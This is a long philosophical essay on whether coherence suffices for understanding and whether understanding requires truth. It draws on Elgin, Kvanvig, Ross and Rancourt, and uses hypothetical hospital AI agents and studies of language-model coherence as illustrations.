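For an agent that correctly treats its database as live, the claims "This is live" and "its orders reach a supplier" have a coherence of 0.9 / (0.9 × 0.9), or about 1.1. The false pair is nine times as coherent because test copies are rare and agreement on something rare is more striking. A rival measure divides the probability that both claims are true by the probability that at least one is, and it gives both pairs a score of 1. Olsson has suggested that the first measure captures how striking an agreement is and the second how complete it is. *Why Coherence Matters*, by Stephan Hartmann and Borut Trpin, notes that the proposed measures can give fundamentally different results. But neither of these two gives the mistaken agent a lower score than the correct one.

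### Delusions, denials and retractions

Both measures depend only on the probabilities of the claims, so they give the same result whichever database the agent is using. This limitation underlies a standard objection to coherence theories, the isolation objection, which holds that a relation among beliefs cannot by itself tell us anything about the world outside them.

When applied to understanding, the objection usually uses an example of delusion. Suppose a drug causes someone to form a detailed, consistent story about what is happening in a hospital. The parts of the story explain one another, but none of it is true. If coherence were enough for understanding, this person would understand the hospital. *Objectual Understanding, Factivity and Belief* (Carter and Gordon, 2016) treats this as perhaps the most serious problem for the view, because the person would count as understanding the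 hospital however far the story was from the facts.

A related objection is that, if coherence is enough for understanding, two people with equally coherent beliefs understand a subject equally well even if each denies everything the other believes about it. Such cases are easy to construct with two claims. If A and B make each other more probable, then so do "not A" and "not B", which is why the mistaken agent and the correct agent above both score more than 1. With three or more claims, the denials of a coherent set need not be coherent. Someone could reply that the two people only understand two different stories, but then coherence doesn't guarantee that either of them understands the hospital.

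The third objection concerns how people talk about understanding. A student may say, "I thought I understood this subject, but my grade suggests I don't". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this retraction makes little sense if understanding doesn't depend on truth. But a bad grade might also reveal gaps in how the student's ideas fitted together, so the example is not decisive. Carter and Gordon give a better one, in which someone credits a friend with understanding quantum mechanics, and a third person disagrees because the books the friend read were shams full of false information. The third person can disagree for this reason without thinking that the friend's picture is incoherent.

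Together these cases make a strong argument that coherence is not enough for understanding. They don't show that understanding excludes all falsehood, or that a false theory can't be understood. Carter and Gordon describe Helena, who masters Ptolemy's theory that the sun and planets circle the earth. If she knows the theory is false, she believes that *according to Ptolemy* the earth is at the centre, which is true. If she takes it to describe the real solar system, they argue, she does not even understand the theory. That last claim seems too strict, since Ptolemy presumably understood his own theory. But in that case Helena certainly fails to understand the solar system, and that failure is the relevant comparison for an agent that has a good grasp of test copies but is connected to a live database.

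### Intelligibility and transparency

Riggs uses the term "intelligibility" for what the deluded person does have, a grasp of order, pattern and connection that need not be very accurate. Grimm calls it "subjective understanding". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions Grimm's term, since one could equally call a false belief "subjective knowledge", and that would not make it a kind of knowledge.

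The distinction is partly about words, but it is useful. Intelligibility helps to explain behaviour, because someone who knows how the test-copy agent's picture fits together can predict that it will place duplicate orders without hesitation. Intelligibility also differs from the *feeling* of understanding, which conspiracy theories often produce and which the philosopher of science Henk de Regt argued is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Intelligibility depends on how a system's commitments are related, so an AI system could have it without feeling anything.

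Zagzebski's transparency requirement implies that someone with a coherent picture can tell whether it amounts to understanding or only to intelligibility. Grimm offers a counterexample. Your refrigerator has stopped working, and when you find the cord out of the socket, you think you understand why the refrigerator is warm. In fact it broke down because of a short circuit, and somebody then pulled out the cord for fear of fire. Your explanation feels exactly as it would if it were true. One could reply that you at least understand that refrigerators need electricity, but that is also a claim about the world, and reflection alone cannot confirm it.

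Grimm (2015) argues more generally, in *Understanding and Transparency*, that understanding something requires an accurate picture of how its parts depend on one another and a reliable connection between that picture and the world. We can perhaps tell by reflection that an inference is *conditionally* reliable, meaning reliable if the data are accurate and representative, but we can't tell by reflection that they are. Grimm does accept transparency in a more limited sense. Someone who understands why a cup of coffee spilled can "see through" the actual situation to a possible one, in which nobody nudged the table and the coffee stayed in the cup. That ability is valuable, but the test-copy agent has it too, since it can work out what would happen if its database were live.

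This limits what an AI system can achieve by examining its own commitments. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) found that before a language model gave its verdict on a piece of language, it already contained information about whether the language was coherent. This information became especially predictive of the verdict in layers 17 and 18 of the network. The study does not establish whether the information causes the verdict. Even if it does, detecting incoherence would not help an agent whose mistake is coherent. The agent would have to look outside its own picture, for example by asking the supplier whether an order had arrived.

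A picture that is both coherent and true may still not give understanding. Kvanvig imagines someone who happens to pick the one accurate history of the Comanches from a shelf of inaccurate ones. He thinks this reader understands the subject, because the source of true beliefs doesn't matter once the reader has grasped how they fit together. Grimm answers with the case of Albert, who hallucinates that his dog has knocked over a vase while, by coincidence, the dog really is knocking over the vase in front of him. Albert's picture is true and coherent, yet he does not seem to understand why the vase fell. Similarly, an agent might misread a label, conclude that a database is live, and be right by luck. An important difference between Kvanvig's case and Grimm's is that the Comanche history is accurate for good reasons, while Albert's hallucination is accurate only by chance. Grimm's case is more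 convincing, and it suggests that how a system came by its picture also matters.

### Whether coherence is evidence of truth

Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that coherence is not a good sign of truth, which is a different claim from saying that it can't replace truth. *On Behalf of the Coherentist* (Merricks 1995) quotes their example of a detective who suspects a Mr Dunnit of murder. She believes that Dunnit had a motive, that witnesses claim to have seen him do it, and that he did it. She also believes that a credible witness claims to have seen him two hundred miles away at the time. These beliefs do not fit together well. Then she finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin, whom the last witness mistook for him. Adding this to her beliefs removes the conflict and makes them more coherent.

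It also makes them less likely to be *all* true. Suppose her original beliefs have a 50% chance of all being true, and the twin story has a 90% chance of being true if they are. The enlarged set then has a 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%, chance of being entirely true. Adding any belief that isn't certain given the rest has this effect. Klein and Warfield concluded that coherence is not "truth conducive", meaning that more coherence does not make truth more likely.

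Merricks replies that they looked at the wrong probability. People want particular beliefs to be true, and the easiest way to have a set with no errors is to believe almost nothing. The belief that Dunnit did it is more probable with the twin than without, and the new belief makes none of the old ones less probable. Olsson's entry gives another reply, that the evidence that came with the new belief should also count. With that evidence included, a larger and more coherent set can be more likely to be wholly true than the smaller one.

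Both replies depend on where the new belief came from. The detective had good evidence for the twin. Suppose instead that the test-copy agent, which believes its orders have no effect, receives an invoice and decides without evidence that the test system must generate sample invoices. With that assumption, the invoice no longer counts against the database being a copy, and the agent's picture is coherent again. But the agent has learned nothing, because it has only protected one false belief with another.

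### Independent witnesses

The best argument that coherence is a sign of truth comes from C. I. Lewis. In 1946 he considered several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each of them could have told many different false stories, so they would be very unlikely to agree if the story were untrue.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a certain database is a test copy, and several technicians check it separately. Each would report "copy" 60% of the time if it were a copy and 20% of the time if it were live. By Bayes's theorem, one report of "copy" raises the probability that it is a copy from 10% to 25%, two raise it to 50%, and three raise it to 75%. Several such reports together can be fairly convincing even though no single technician is very reliable.

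This calculation requires the reports to be independent. If A is the claim that the database is a copy, and E₁ and E₂ are the first two reports, the condition is:

P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A)

The same must hold when A is false. This means that once the facts about the database are fixed, knowing what the first technician said doesn't help you predict what the second will say. If the later technicians only repeat the first, the probability stays at 25% however many there are.

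Each report must also have some value on its own. BonJour thought that agreement among witnesses could produce justification even if none of them was individually credible. Michael Huemer and Olsson showed that this is false on the standard definitions of independence and lack of credibility. If two reports are independent and neither alone changes the probability of A, the two together don't change it either. Huemer later doubted those definitions, but they remain the usual ones. Under them, coherence can strengthen existing support but can't create it.

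Even with independent and partly reliable witnesses, more coherence does not always mean more truth. If two of the technicians agree that the database is a copy, their agreement scores 10 on Shogenji's measure, and the probability that they are right is 50%. If two equally reliable technicians agree that it is live, the score is only about 1.1, but the probability is nearly 99%, because most databases are live. Olsson, and separately Luc Bovens and Hartmann, proved more generally that no informative measure of coherence always rises with the probability of truth. Critics dispute some of the assumptions in these proofs, including what to hold fixed in the comparison. In computer simulations by Staffan Angere, higher coherence usually went with higher probability. So coherence may still be a useful rule of thumb, and incoherence is often a good reason to reconsider one's beliefs.

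The statements of a single AI model fail the independence condition. Suppose the hospital agent writes that the database is a copy, then that its orders reach nobody, and then that a duplicate would do no harm. The same network produced all three statements, the last two with the first already in its context. Even if the database is live, a model that has made the first statement is much more likely to make the others. Running the model again from the start removes the influence of its earlier answers, but it still has the same training and gets the same misleading clue, such as the word "test" in the database's name. Twenty runs that agree are therefore good evidence about how the model responds to that clue, but may be very little evidence about the database.

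*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) illustrates this problem with contracts that give ordinary words special meanings. In one test, a clause required a distributor to report unauthorized use of the "Trademarks". A language model answered a question about the contract incorrectly without the definition of that term and correctly with it. A wrong answer like this can fit every passage the model has seen, so showing the model the missing definition would be more useful than asking it again.

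### Potemkin understanding

So far we have assumed that the hospital agents are coherent, but whether real AI systems are coherent has to be tested. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) found that the models it tested often were not. The title refers to Potemkin villages, façades that supposedly had nothing behind them.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" starts from the premise that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake. The paper uses the term "keystone" for a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if they interpret the concept correctly. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers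 the keystone questions correctly but still misinterprets the concept. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write a verse that followed it, and then recognized that its own words did not rhyme.

The researchers used definitions as keystones and tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time when producing examples of it and 40% of the time when editing them. They were wrong about 28% of the time when judging whether something was an example, which is a score of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing.

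These failures could have come from a consistent but mistaken idea of each concept. To find out, the researchers asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation whether it was an example. They doubled the rate of disagreement so that a score of 1 would again mean chance. The overall incoherence score was 0.22, so the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time.

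In another test, each model answered a standard exam question, wrote related questions, answered them, and graded the answers, including some it had deliberately made slightly wrong. The table compares some older models with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Both columns use the doubled scale.

| Model | Incoherence about its own examples | Disagreement when grading its own answers |
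|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.04 | 0.50 |

The reasoning models were more coherent about their own examples but disagreed more with their own answers. Both tests compare a model with itself, yet a model can look coherent on one and incoherent on the other. Calling a model coherent therefore means little without saying in what respect.

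*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a forum post, objects that students also memorize definitions they can't apply, that the study had no human comparison group, and that doubling the scores makes the results look worse. The first two criticisms seem right. The post goes too far in halving the rates for producing and editing examples, because Mancoridis and colleagues say they doubled only the classification scores in that part of the study. The rhyme example is also less alien than they suggest. A person can know what a perfect circle is, draw a bad one, and see that it is bad, so failing to produce something is weaker evidence of misunderstanding than failing to recognize it.

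The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, so its rates are a poor guide to current systems. Its method is still useful because it checks whether a model's explanations agree with what the model does. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) suggests that coherent explanations can still mislead. Chacón Sartori had language models choose settings for two kinds of software and explain their choices. In the first task, optimizing how a compiler turns source code into a running program, the models could observe little of what determined the result. Their choices worked more often than their explanations were correct, by 31 percentage points. In the second, tuning the training of a machine-learning system, they could observe much more, and their explanations were correct more often than their choices worked, by 30 points. The explanations were coherent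 in both tasks, so their coherence did not show whether the explanations were wrong or the choices had failed. However, the tasks also differ in many other ways, and two tasks are too few to establish that the reversal is due to what the models could observe.

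## Whether understanding can rest on falsehoods

A coherent picture must have some connection to the facts to count as understanding, but this does not mean that every part of it must be true. Factivists hold that understanding requires truth. Martín-Villuendas (2025), in *Scientific Understanding*, calls this the most accepted approach in the debate about science. The philosopher Catherine Elgin is its most influential opponent. In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (2022), she points out that scientists rely on models they know to be inaccurate and expect to replace them with better models, not with the exact truth. If she is right, an AI system could understand its situation partly through falsehoods.

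### The house fire

Understanding *why* something happened depends on truth more than other kinds of understanding do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on a case from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, describes a house that burned down because of faulty wiring. Suppose the owner blames an arsonist instead. She may have a plausible story, with a motive and a broken window, but she does not understand why her house burned down, because she has the cause wrong.

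An event also has to be real for anyone to understand why it happens. Rancourt (2014) notes in *Better understanding through falsehood* that nobody can understand why rocks float in air, because they don't. He separates this from the question of whether the beliefs that support understanding must all be true. Someone who understands why boats float, for example, relies on beliefs about density and pressure. The dispute over factivism is about these supporting beliefs, not about whether people can understand false theories, as Ptolemy presumably understood his own.

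If a van of insulin arrives and the test-copy agent concludes that somebody must have telephoned the supplier, the agent is in the same position as the house owner and does not understand why the van came. Whether it understands the hospital is harder to judge, because its picture of the hospital contains hundreds of claims and no single one of them settles the question.

Philosophers take three main positions on this kind of objectual understanding. *The Truth About Better Understanding?* (Ross 2021) defends strict factivism, the view that only true commitments make up a person's understanding. Rancourt imagines Sally, an expert on the circulatory system of bats who is wrong about one minor detail. A strict factivist can still say that Sally understands the system because of her other beliefs about it, and that her mistake adds nothing to that understanding. Moderate factivists, such as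 Kvanvig, require the central commitments to be true but tolerate false peripheral ones. Non-factivists, such as Elgin, hold that understanding can include false central commitments.

### Elgin's argument

Elgin's main argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Science gives people understanding of phenomena such as the behaviour of gases.
2. The accounts that provide this understanding contain central claims that are not true.
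3. Scientists cannot remove those claims without losing some of the understanding.
4. So understanding can have falsehoods at its centre, which means that it is not factive.

Her standard example is the ideal gas law:

PV = nRT

Here P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas in moles, T its temperature and R a constant. One can derive the law by adding up the forces of many particles bouncing off the walls of a container. Unlike the particles of any real gas, the particles in this derivation have no size, do not attract one another and lose no energy when they collide.

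Physicists have more accurate equations. The van der Waals equation corrects for attraction between the molecules, with a constant a, and for their size, with a constant b:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre container, the ideal gas law and the van der Waals equation give pressures that differ by less than half a percent. In a one-litre container, the first gives about 24.6 atmospheres and the second about 22.1. The virial equation can be made as accurate as desired by adding terms. Elgin argues that scientists still keep the ideal gas law because the extra terms can hide the relation between pressure, volume and temperature when nothing else makes a difference.

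Elgin uses the term "felicitous falsehoods" for models that misrepresent their targets in ways that reveal something a fuller description would obscure. She borrows an example about dripping taps from the philosopher Angela Potochnik. Near the point where a drop breaks off, physicists can treat the water as a vertical line and ignore gravity. This simplified model shows why different liquids have the same shape at the breaking point. Elgin argues that even if someone could calculate the real drop in full detail, the result would not reveal that gravity was irrelevant or that other liquids followed the same pattern.

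Not every useful fiction supports understanding. Elgin's *Models in Scientific Understanding* says that someone understands a topic when they endorse a connected network of commitments that is "grounded in fact" and "duly responsive to evidence", and that lets them draw worthwhile inferences. The commitments must also be in reflective equilibrium, which roughly means that they support one another and that the whole is at least as reasonable as any available alternative. Her *Understanding and The Facts* (2007) requires "a sufficient but not slavish sensitivity to the facts".

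The philosopher Lisa Warenski tested this requirement on the Central Park Five, teenagers whom New York courts wrongly convicted of assault. The newspapers' story seemed coherent to many white New Yorkers, so Warenski worried that Elgin could not criticize it. In *Replies*, Elgin (2020) answers that coherence is not her test and that the story was not coherent either. The police had coerced the confessions, which contradicted one another, and the defendants could not have got from one crime scene to the other in time. These facts were reason to reject the story without first establishing who committed the crime.

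The reply is good but limited. It also lets Elgin answer Carter and Gordon's example of a reader of sham physics books, since a network built from such books is not grounded in fact. But evidence matters because it bears on what actually happened, so truth still has a large role in her account, which denies only that every central commitment must be true.

Two further cases concern how understanding improves. Ross quotes Elgin's example of an eight-year-old who thinks humans descended from apes. Strictly, humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not an ape. But the child has some grasp of evolution, and certainly more than one who thinks humans descended from butterflies. In astronomy, Copernicus had the earth circling the sun, Kepler replaced the circle with an ellipse, and Newton added gravitational attraction. Each step improved people's understanding of the heavens,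 although Copernicus's theory and its successors were all false.

Emma Gordon has suggested that Copernicus's errors, such as his belief that the sun had an absolute position in space, were peripheral. Elgin replies that his use of circular motion is much harder to set aside. The American Physical Society's *Copernicus and the Aesthetic Impulse* supports Elgin, describing uniform circular motion as one of the two principles Copernicus had to offer.

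### Whether the falsehoods can be removed

Few people in this debate would deny that science gives understanding, so critics mostly attack the other premises. Nawar (2019), in *Veritism refuted?*, argues that scientists could replace the falsehoods with truths. For example, "PV = nRT" is false of real gases, but "approximately, PV = nRT" is true. Chemists also often describe the equation as a limiting law that holds as pressure approaches zero, and read that way it is accurate. The claim that molecules have no size is not even approximately true, so Nawar replaces it with the longer claim that molecules do have a size but that it is irrelevant under certain conditions.

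Elgin answers that most of these truths can't replace the idealization. A physicist can't calculate a pressure from the statement that an equation is a useful idealization. Elgin also thinks qualifications can mislead. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that speakers should not give more information than the occasion requires, so anyone who writes out the long virial equation implies that all its terms matter. Nawar objects that this concerns how scientists communicate, not what they grasp, and that a speaker can always add that the extra terms are unimportant. Elgin replies that Grice's rule works in conversation because irrelevant detail also gets in the way of understanding.

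Idealized models plausibly help people understand the world, because people can attend to only a few things at once. Elgin goes further and says that even an omniscient God would do well to use such models to understand patterns in fluids or populations. This is hard to accept, because an omniscient being would presumably already know which factors make no difference.

She takes a better argument from the philosopher Paul Teller. The speed of sound in air depends on temperature, pressure and the mix of gases, all of which vary slightly within any real sample, so there is no exact speed at which sound crosses it. To state one, a scientist has to assume, falsely, that the air is uniform. A range might be true, but much of physics consists of exact equations.

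Nawar's most useful point holds despite these replies. Someone who takes PV = nRT to be exactly true understands gases less well than someone who knows it is an approximation, and the second person's advantage is knowing a truth. The calculation may still require the false equation, but a person who uses it well seems to need a true belief as well.

The philosopher Michael Strevens goes further and denies that a properly used idealization makes a false claim about its target. He distinguishes factors that bring an event about from factors that merely accompany it. When a baseball breaks a window, the players' shouts also make the glass vibrate, but the window would have broken without them. An idealization marks factors like the shouts. In a passage that Ross quotes, Strevens writes that it "correctly represents certain actual factors as not making a difference". On this view, a model in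 which molecules do not attract one another represents their attraction as irrelevant to the behaviour in question, which is correct at low pressure.

Elgin agrees that harmless inaccuracies are the ones that make no difference, but she thinks Strevens understates their value. He shows that scientists *may* leave out factors that make no difference, and she thinks they *ought* to. Population biologists, for example, treat a species as infinitely large so that chance fluctuations cancel out and the effects of other factors become visible. But what she says we learn from idealizations is itself true, for example that gravity makes no difference to the shape of a breaking drop. A factivist can accept everything she says about the value of the model and count only these truths as the understanding.

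### Ladders and orreries

Elgin's conclusion also assumes that if people cannot reach some understanding without a falsehood, the falsehood is part of that understanding. Insa Lawler denies this. On her view, scientists extract true information from a false model, and only that information is part of the content of their understanding. A climber may need a ladder to reach a roof, but the ladder is not part of the roof. *Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods*, by Soazig Le Bihan, similarly concludes that the falsehoods in Elgin's own examples are valuable as instruments but do not provide understanding in themselves.

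The first of Elgin's two main answers is that understanding need not involve grasping an explanation whose content one could extract. She takes an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, in which someone can work an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. This person can use it to show why planets sometimes appear to move backwards, and what would happen if Mercury were further from the sun, but cannot explain any of it in words. Ross suggests in reply that the person may have true beliefs about how the planets move but lack the vocabulary to state them.

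Elgin also argues that the extraction may be impossible. Scientists often have no reason to accept what they extract from a model except the model itself, so if they "kick away the ladder", their conclusions might be true but nobody would have grounds for believing them. This shows that scientists have to keep the model, but it doesn't quite show that the model's falsehoods are part of what they understand. An astronomer who threw away her telescope would lose her grounds for many beliefs about Jupiter, yet the telescope is not part of her understanding of Jupiter.

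Another defence of truth distinguishes believing a claim from accepting it. Accepting a claim, in the sense Elgin takes from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, means being willing and able to use it in inference or action when one's aims are cognitive, such as predicting or explaining. People can decide to accept something they think is false, but they usually can't decide to believe it. A physicist using the ideal gas law, for example, accepts that molecules are points without believing it. Nawar concludes that someone who thinks truth is the goal of belief has no reason to object to the law, since nobody believes anything false.

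Elgin agrees about the physicist. "I do not, of course, advocate, believing falsehoods", she writes. But she thinks a theory of objectual understanding should be about what people accept, because acceptance determines which premises they are prepared to reason from. If she is right, a physicist's understanding of gases includes a false claim that the physicist doesn't believe. Nawar's distinction defends the value of true belief but doesn't show that understanding is factive, and he presents it as a fallback for factivists who lose the argument about idealization.

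In *Abandoning Veritism*, Potochnik argues that the burden of proof is misplaced and that factivists should have to show why it is philosophically important to sideline what idealizations contribute. But in practice we need to know whether that contribution comes from the falsehood itself or from a related truth, because otherwise we can't tell what a system would lose if it had the falsehood without the truth.

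### Better understanding through false beliefs

Ross tries to find the truths in Elgin's other cases. A child who comes to believe that humans descended from apes will normally also come to believe, truly, that humans have non-human ancestors, have a lot in common with apes, and changed gradually. Ross compares this to a traveller from Espoo who tells a London bartender that he is from nearby Helsinki. The bartender learns from this falsehood that the man is Finnish and used to cold winters, and would have learned less from the truth.

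Ross uses two thought experiments to argue that only true beliefs contribute to understanding. In the first, two children share the false belief that humans descended from apes, but one of them thinks it happened overnight. The other child understands evolution better, and the shared false belief can't explain the difference. In the second, two children have the same true beliefs about evolution, and one then adds the belief that humans descended from apes, without learning or inferring anything true. Ross sees no reason to think this child now understands evolution any better. He argues similarly that astronomers who thought the sun went round the earth understood the heavens better than people who explained them by the will of gods, because the astronomers had learned that many celestial bodies follow regular paths.

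Rancourt describes a case that is harder for factivists. Two physics students have the same mathematical ability. One has learned only general relativity, which Rancourt assumes for the sake of argument to be exactly true. The other has learned Newton's mechanics and believes that theory is exactly true. When asked how the planets move, the first student spends hours on Einstein's equations without reaching an answer, while the second works out orbits that are approximately right. Teachers and psychologists usually judge understanding by whether people can answer new questions and reason well about a topic. By both measures, the student with the false theory understands planetary motion better.

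An obvious objection is that this student also correctly believes that Newton's mechanics is accurate enough for practical purposes, and that this belief explains her success. Rancourt replies that the student's derivations start from Newton's laws, not from any claim about their accuracy. Ross could answer with a distinction he takes from the philosopher Paulina Sliwa, between understanding something and having the capacity to understand it. On this view, Newton's laws put the student in a position to understand an orbit, but she understands it only when she works out something true.

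The disagreement therefore depends on whether understanding consists in having truths or in being able to find them. Someone who holds an ability-based account of understanding has good reason to side with Rancourt. Henk de Regt's view of models is similar. According to Nawar, he thinks models should be productive but need not be accurate representations, and compares them with maps, which would be hard to use if they were too accurate. On such views, a false theory can give real understanding if it is effective enough.

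Rancourt argues that true beliefs can also do harm. Someone who learns only that President Kennedy's brain went missing in the 1960s may reason worse about the assassination, because the fact suggests a cover-up. Rancourt says there is strong evidence that Robert Kennedy took the brain so that it could be buried. A true belief may have misled the hospital agent in the same way. If the live database's name really does contain the word "test", the agent's false commitment began with an accurate observation.

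But Rancourt does not think that error is as good as truth. Holding a person's cognitive abilities fixed, he ranks five states from most to least understanding:

1. having true beliefs and being able to use them;
2. having true beliefs that are too hard to use, together with useful falsehoods that one knows to be false;
3. having useful false beliefs;
4. having true beliefs that one cannot use;
5. having useless false beliefs.

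A student who believes Newton's mechanics does better than one who struggles with Einstein's equations, but she would do better still if she knew that Newton's mechanics is an approximation. Her mistake will eventually show, because a false belief always implies other falsehoods and she doesn't know where to stop trusting hers.

### Idealizations and mistakes

Elgin, Nawar and Rancourt disagree about factivism, but all three think it matters whether a person knows that a useful claim is false. Elgin says people should be aware of whether they accept something as true or as a felicitous falsehood. We can therefore distinguish idealizations from mistakes whether or not factivism is right. A system treats a false claim as an idealization if it uses the claim with some grasp of where it stops holding, and makes a mistake if it takes the claim to be true. The same sentence, such as "deliveries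 take two days", could be either.

The two-day agent's single figure for delivery time is an idealization. Suppose a ward has three weeks' supply of gloves. The gloves won't run out whether the next delivery takes one day or four, so the agent can safely plan with the single figure. If the same ward has two days' supply of insulin, a four-day delivery would arrive too late, so the agent should stop relying on the figure. The agent's grasp of the figure's limits consists in handling these two cases differently. Elgin ties acceptance to cognitive aims, and the agent's aims are mostly practical, but the distinction still applies easily. Elgin would say that the agent understands deliveries partly through a falsehood. Nawar would attribute the understanding to the agent's true commitment that deliveries vary between one and four days. On either view, the simplification does not prevent the agent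 from understanding its situation.

The same defence doesn't apply to the test-copy agent. Someone could harmlessly reason about a live database *as if* it were a copy, for instance by drafting a month of orders to see what they would cost, as long as she dropped the pretence before sending anything. The test-copy agent wouldn't drop the assumption, because it doesn't regard it as an assumption. If it explains away every invoice, it also fails Elgin's requirement of responsiveness to evidence. So even the best-known argument for non-factivism gives no reason to think that this agent understands what its orders do.

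A mistake may not always rule out understanding. Ross describes crows on an island in British Columbia that open whelks by dropping them on rocks from about five metres. The biologist Zach used a model to show that this height strikes a good balance between the energy the crows spend and the chance that the shell breaks. To keep the calculation simple, he treated all flight as horizontal, although flying upwards is harder work. John Greco holds that a scientist who doesn't realize that a model is idealized understands only the model. Ross thinks that a reader who misses the assumption about flight can still understand why the crows behave as they do, and this seems right, because the mistake has almost no effect on the answer. Similarly, an agent that believed every delivery took exactly two days could still understand the supply of gloves well, but it would have no warning that the same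 belief could mislead it about insulin.

Copernicus is the most important test because he really believed that planetary motion was circular. This belief doesn't seem to be a felicitous falsehood by Elgin's own standard, because Copernicus didn't know he was simplifying. Kareem Khalifa suggests that such false theories can give a forerunner of scientific understanding rather than understanding itself. That seems ungenerous to Copernicus, who was right that the earth moves around the sun and could use this to explain a good deal. More plausibly, he understood the earth's motion fairly well but was wrong about something central to his account of it.

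This counts against a moderate factivism that requires *every* central commitment to be true, but it does not show that the circles were part of Copernicus's understanding. Ross can attribute that understanding to the truths that came with them. This mistake did so little damage because the earth's orbit is very nearly circular. Copernicus had no reason to doubt the circles. When one circle did not fit a planet's motion, his principle allowed him to combine several, but not to try another shape.

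An agent can therefore be mistaken and still understand a fair amount, particularly when its mistakes are close to the truth for the purpose at hand. This gives little reason to say that the test-copy agent understands its situation. Describing a nearly circular orbit as a circle is close to the truth, but the agent believes a live database is a test copy, which is not close in any way that matters to the supplier.

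### Telling an idealization from a mistake in an AI system

The two-day agent describes its figure as a simplification in its notes, but a language model can write this and still treat the figure as exact. Elgin's account of how scientists use models suggests checking instead whether the agent knows which inferences the figure supports and which it blocks. A person has to know this about a model to use it correctly. Nuclear physicists, for example, model the nucleus as a liquid drop for some purposes and as a rigid shell for others, without concluding that it is a liquid with a rigid shell.

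One could therefore give the agent a task in which the simplification would do harm and see whether it stops relying on it without a reminder. When ordering insulin, for example, the agent should order early or keep a reserve. An agent with a fixed habit of keeping reserves would do the same, so the test also needs the opposite case. If the supplier starts to guarantee two-day delivery, an agent that was allowing for variation in delivery times should reduce its reserve, while an agent acting from habit will not.

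The agent's reaction to a late delivery can also show how it understands the two-day figure. If it treats two days as a planning figure, it will see nothing unusual in a delivery on the fourth day. If it takes the figure for the truth, it will need to explain the delay, and it may report the supplier for breach of contract or order the same insulin again. Another test is to ask the agent how likely an order is to arrive by the third day. An answer of 100% would suggest that it takes the figure for the truth, regardless of what is in the notes.

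Direct challenges are harder to interpret. The language models that Slocum and colleagues instructed to treat a false claim as true often gave it up under pressure, which suggests that they had only been going along with it. But someone who uses an idealization can admit that it is false and keep using it. A physicist readily admits that molecules have a size and still uses PV = nRT. It would be a good sign if an agent admitted that delivery times vary, explained why it still plans on two days, and said when it would stop doing so.

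An agent might pass all these tests by imitating careful planners, so evidence from inside the model could help. Sutradhar and Roger found words such as "false" in a small model's internal activity when it processed a false statement in its prompt. A similar internal mark on the two-day figure would be a reason to think the agent doesn't believe it. The evidence would be much better if removing the mark made the agent rely on the figure for insulin too, because the mark would then be part of what limits the figure's use.

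Knowledge of a claim's limits may also be stored outside the language model, in notes or instructions that the larger system supplies. That is enough if the system reliably consults them, but it makes the idealization easy to lose. Suppose the agent shortens its notes to save space, and "deliveries take one to four days, plan with two" becomes "deliveries take two days". The idealization has become a mistake, although the language model has not changed. The agent will order gloves exactly as before, so the pharmacist may not notice the mistake until an insulin delivery is late.

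## Which false commitments undermine understanding

The old-address agent and the test-copy agent are both mistaken, and neither treats its false commitment as a simplification. The difference between idealizations and mistakes therefore can't explain why only the test-copy agent seems to misunderstand the hospital. Moderate factivism explains this by holding that a false commitment about something peripheral makes a person's understanding of a subject somewhat poorer, while one about something central prevents them from understanding it at all.

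In *Responses to Critics*, Kvanvig (2009) calls his version of this view "quasi-factive". On his account, a person's understanding consists of the true information they grasp, and peripheral falsehoods are not part of it.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several remaining gaps in the view. Defenders of the view need to say what makes a commitment central and where a subject's periphery ends. They also need to explain why one central error should cancel someone's understanding of a large subject when all their peripheral beliefs about it are true.

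### The boating accident

Riggs (2009), in *Understanding, Knowledge, and the Meno Requirement*, imagines that he understands his wife very well. He can predict what she will do. He knows that she refuses to travel on water, and he believes the cause is a boating accident when she was three. He has watched her try and fail to overcome this fear, and he sees how the failures have affected her character. In fact, she fell off a pier when she was two, after her parents let her wander off on holiday, and they later invented the boating accident to hide their neglect. Riggs's false belief seems central to his picture of his wife, yet it would be strange to conclude that he doesn't understand her.

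Kvanvig replies that this depends on what exactly Riggs is supposed to understand. If it is his wife's psychology, then the origin of her fear is not central. If it is the story of her life, then the origin probably is central, and Riggs does not understand that story. Gordon (2019), in *Elgin on understanding*, treats Copernicus in a similar way. In her view he did not understand the cosmos, but nobody does, since physicists think that about 70% of it is dark energy, which they don't understand. He did understand the relationship between the earth and the sun, and his false belief about the sun's absolute position was not central to that. (Elgin's objection about his circles still stands.)

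According to these replies, how central an error is depends on the target of understanding, which makes moderate factivism less harsh. Someone who makes one central error can fail to understand a whole subject but still understand smaller subjects within it. The test-copy agent, for example, may understand very well how the wards use insulin. But defenders of the view could credit anyone with understanding by narrowing the target until it excludes the error, so we have to choose the target before looking for errors. Here the target is the deployment context, which includes what the agent's actions affect, so the test-copy agent's error falls within it.

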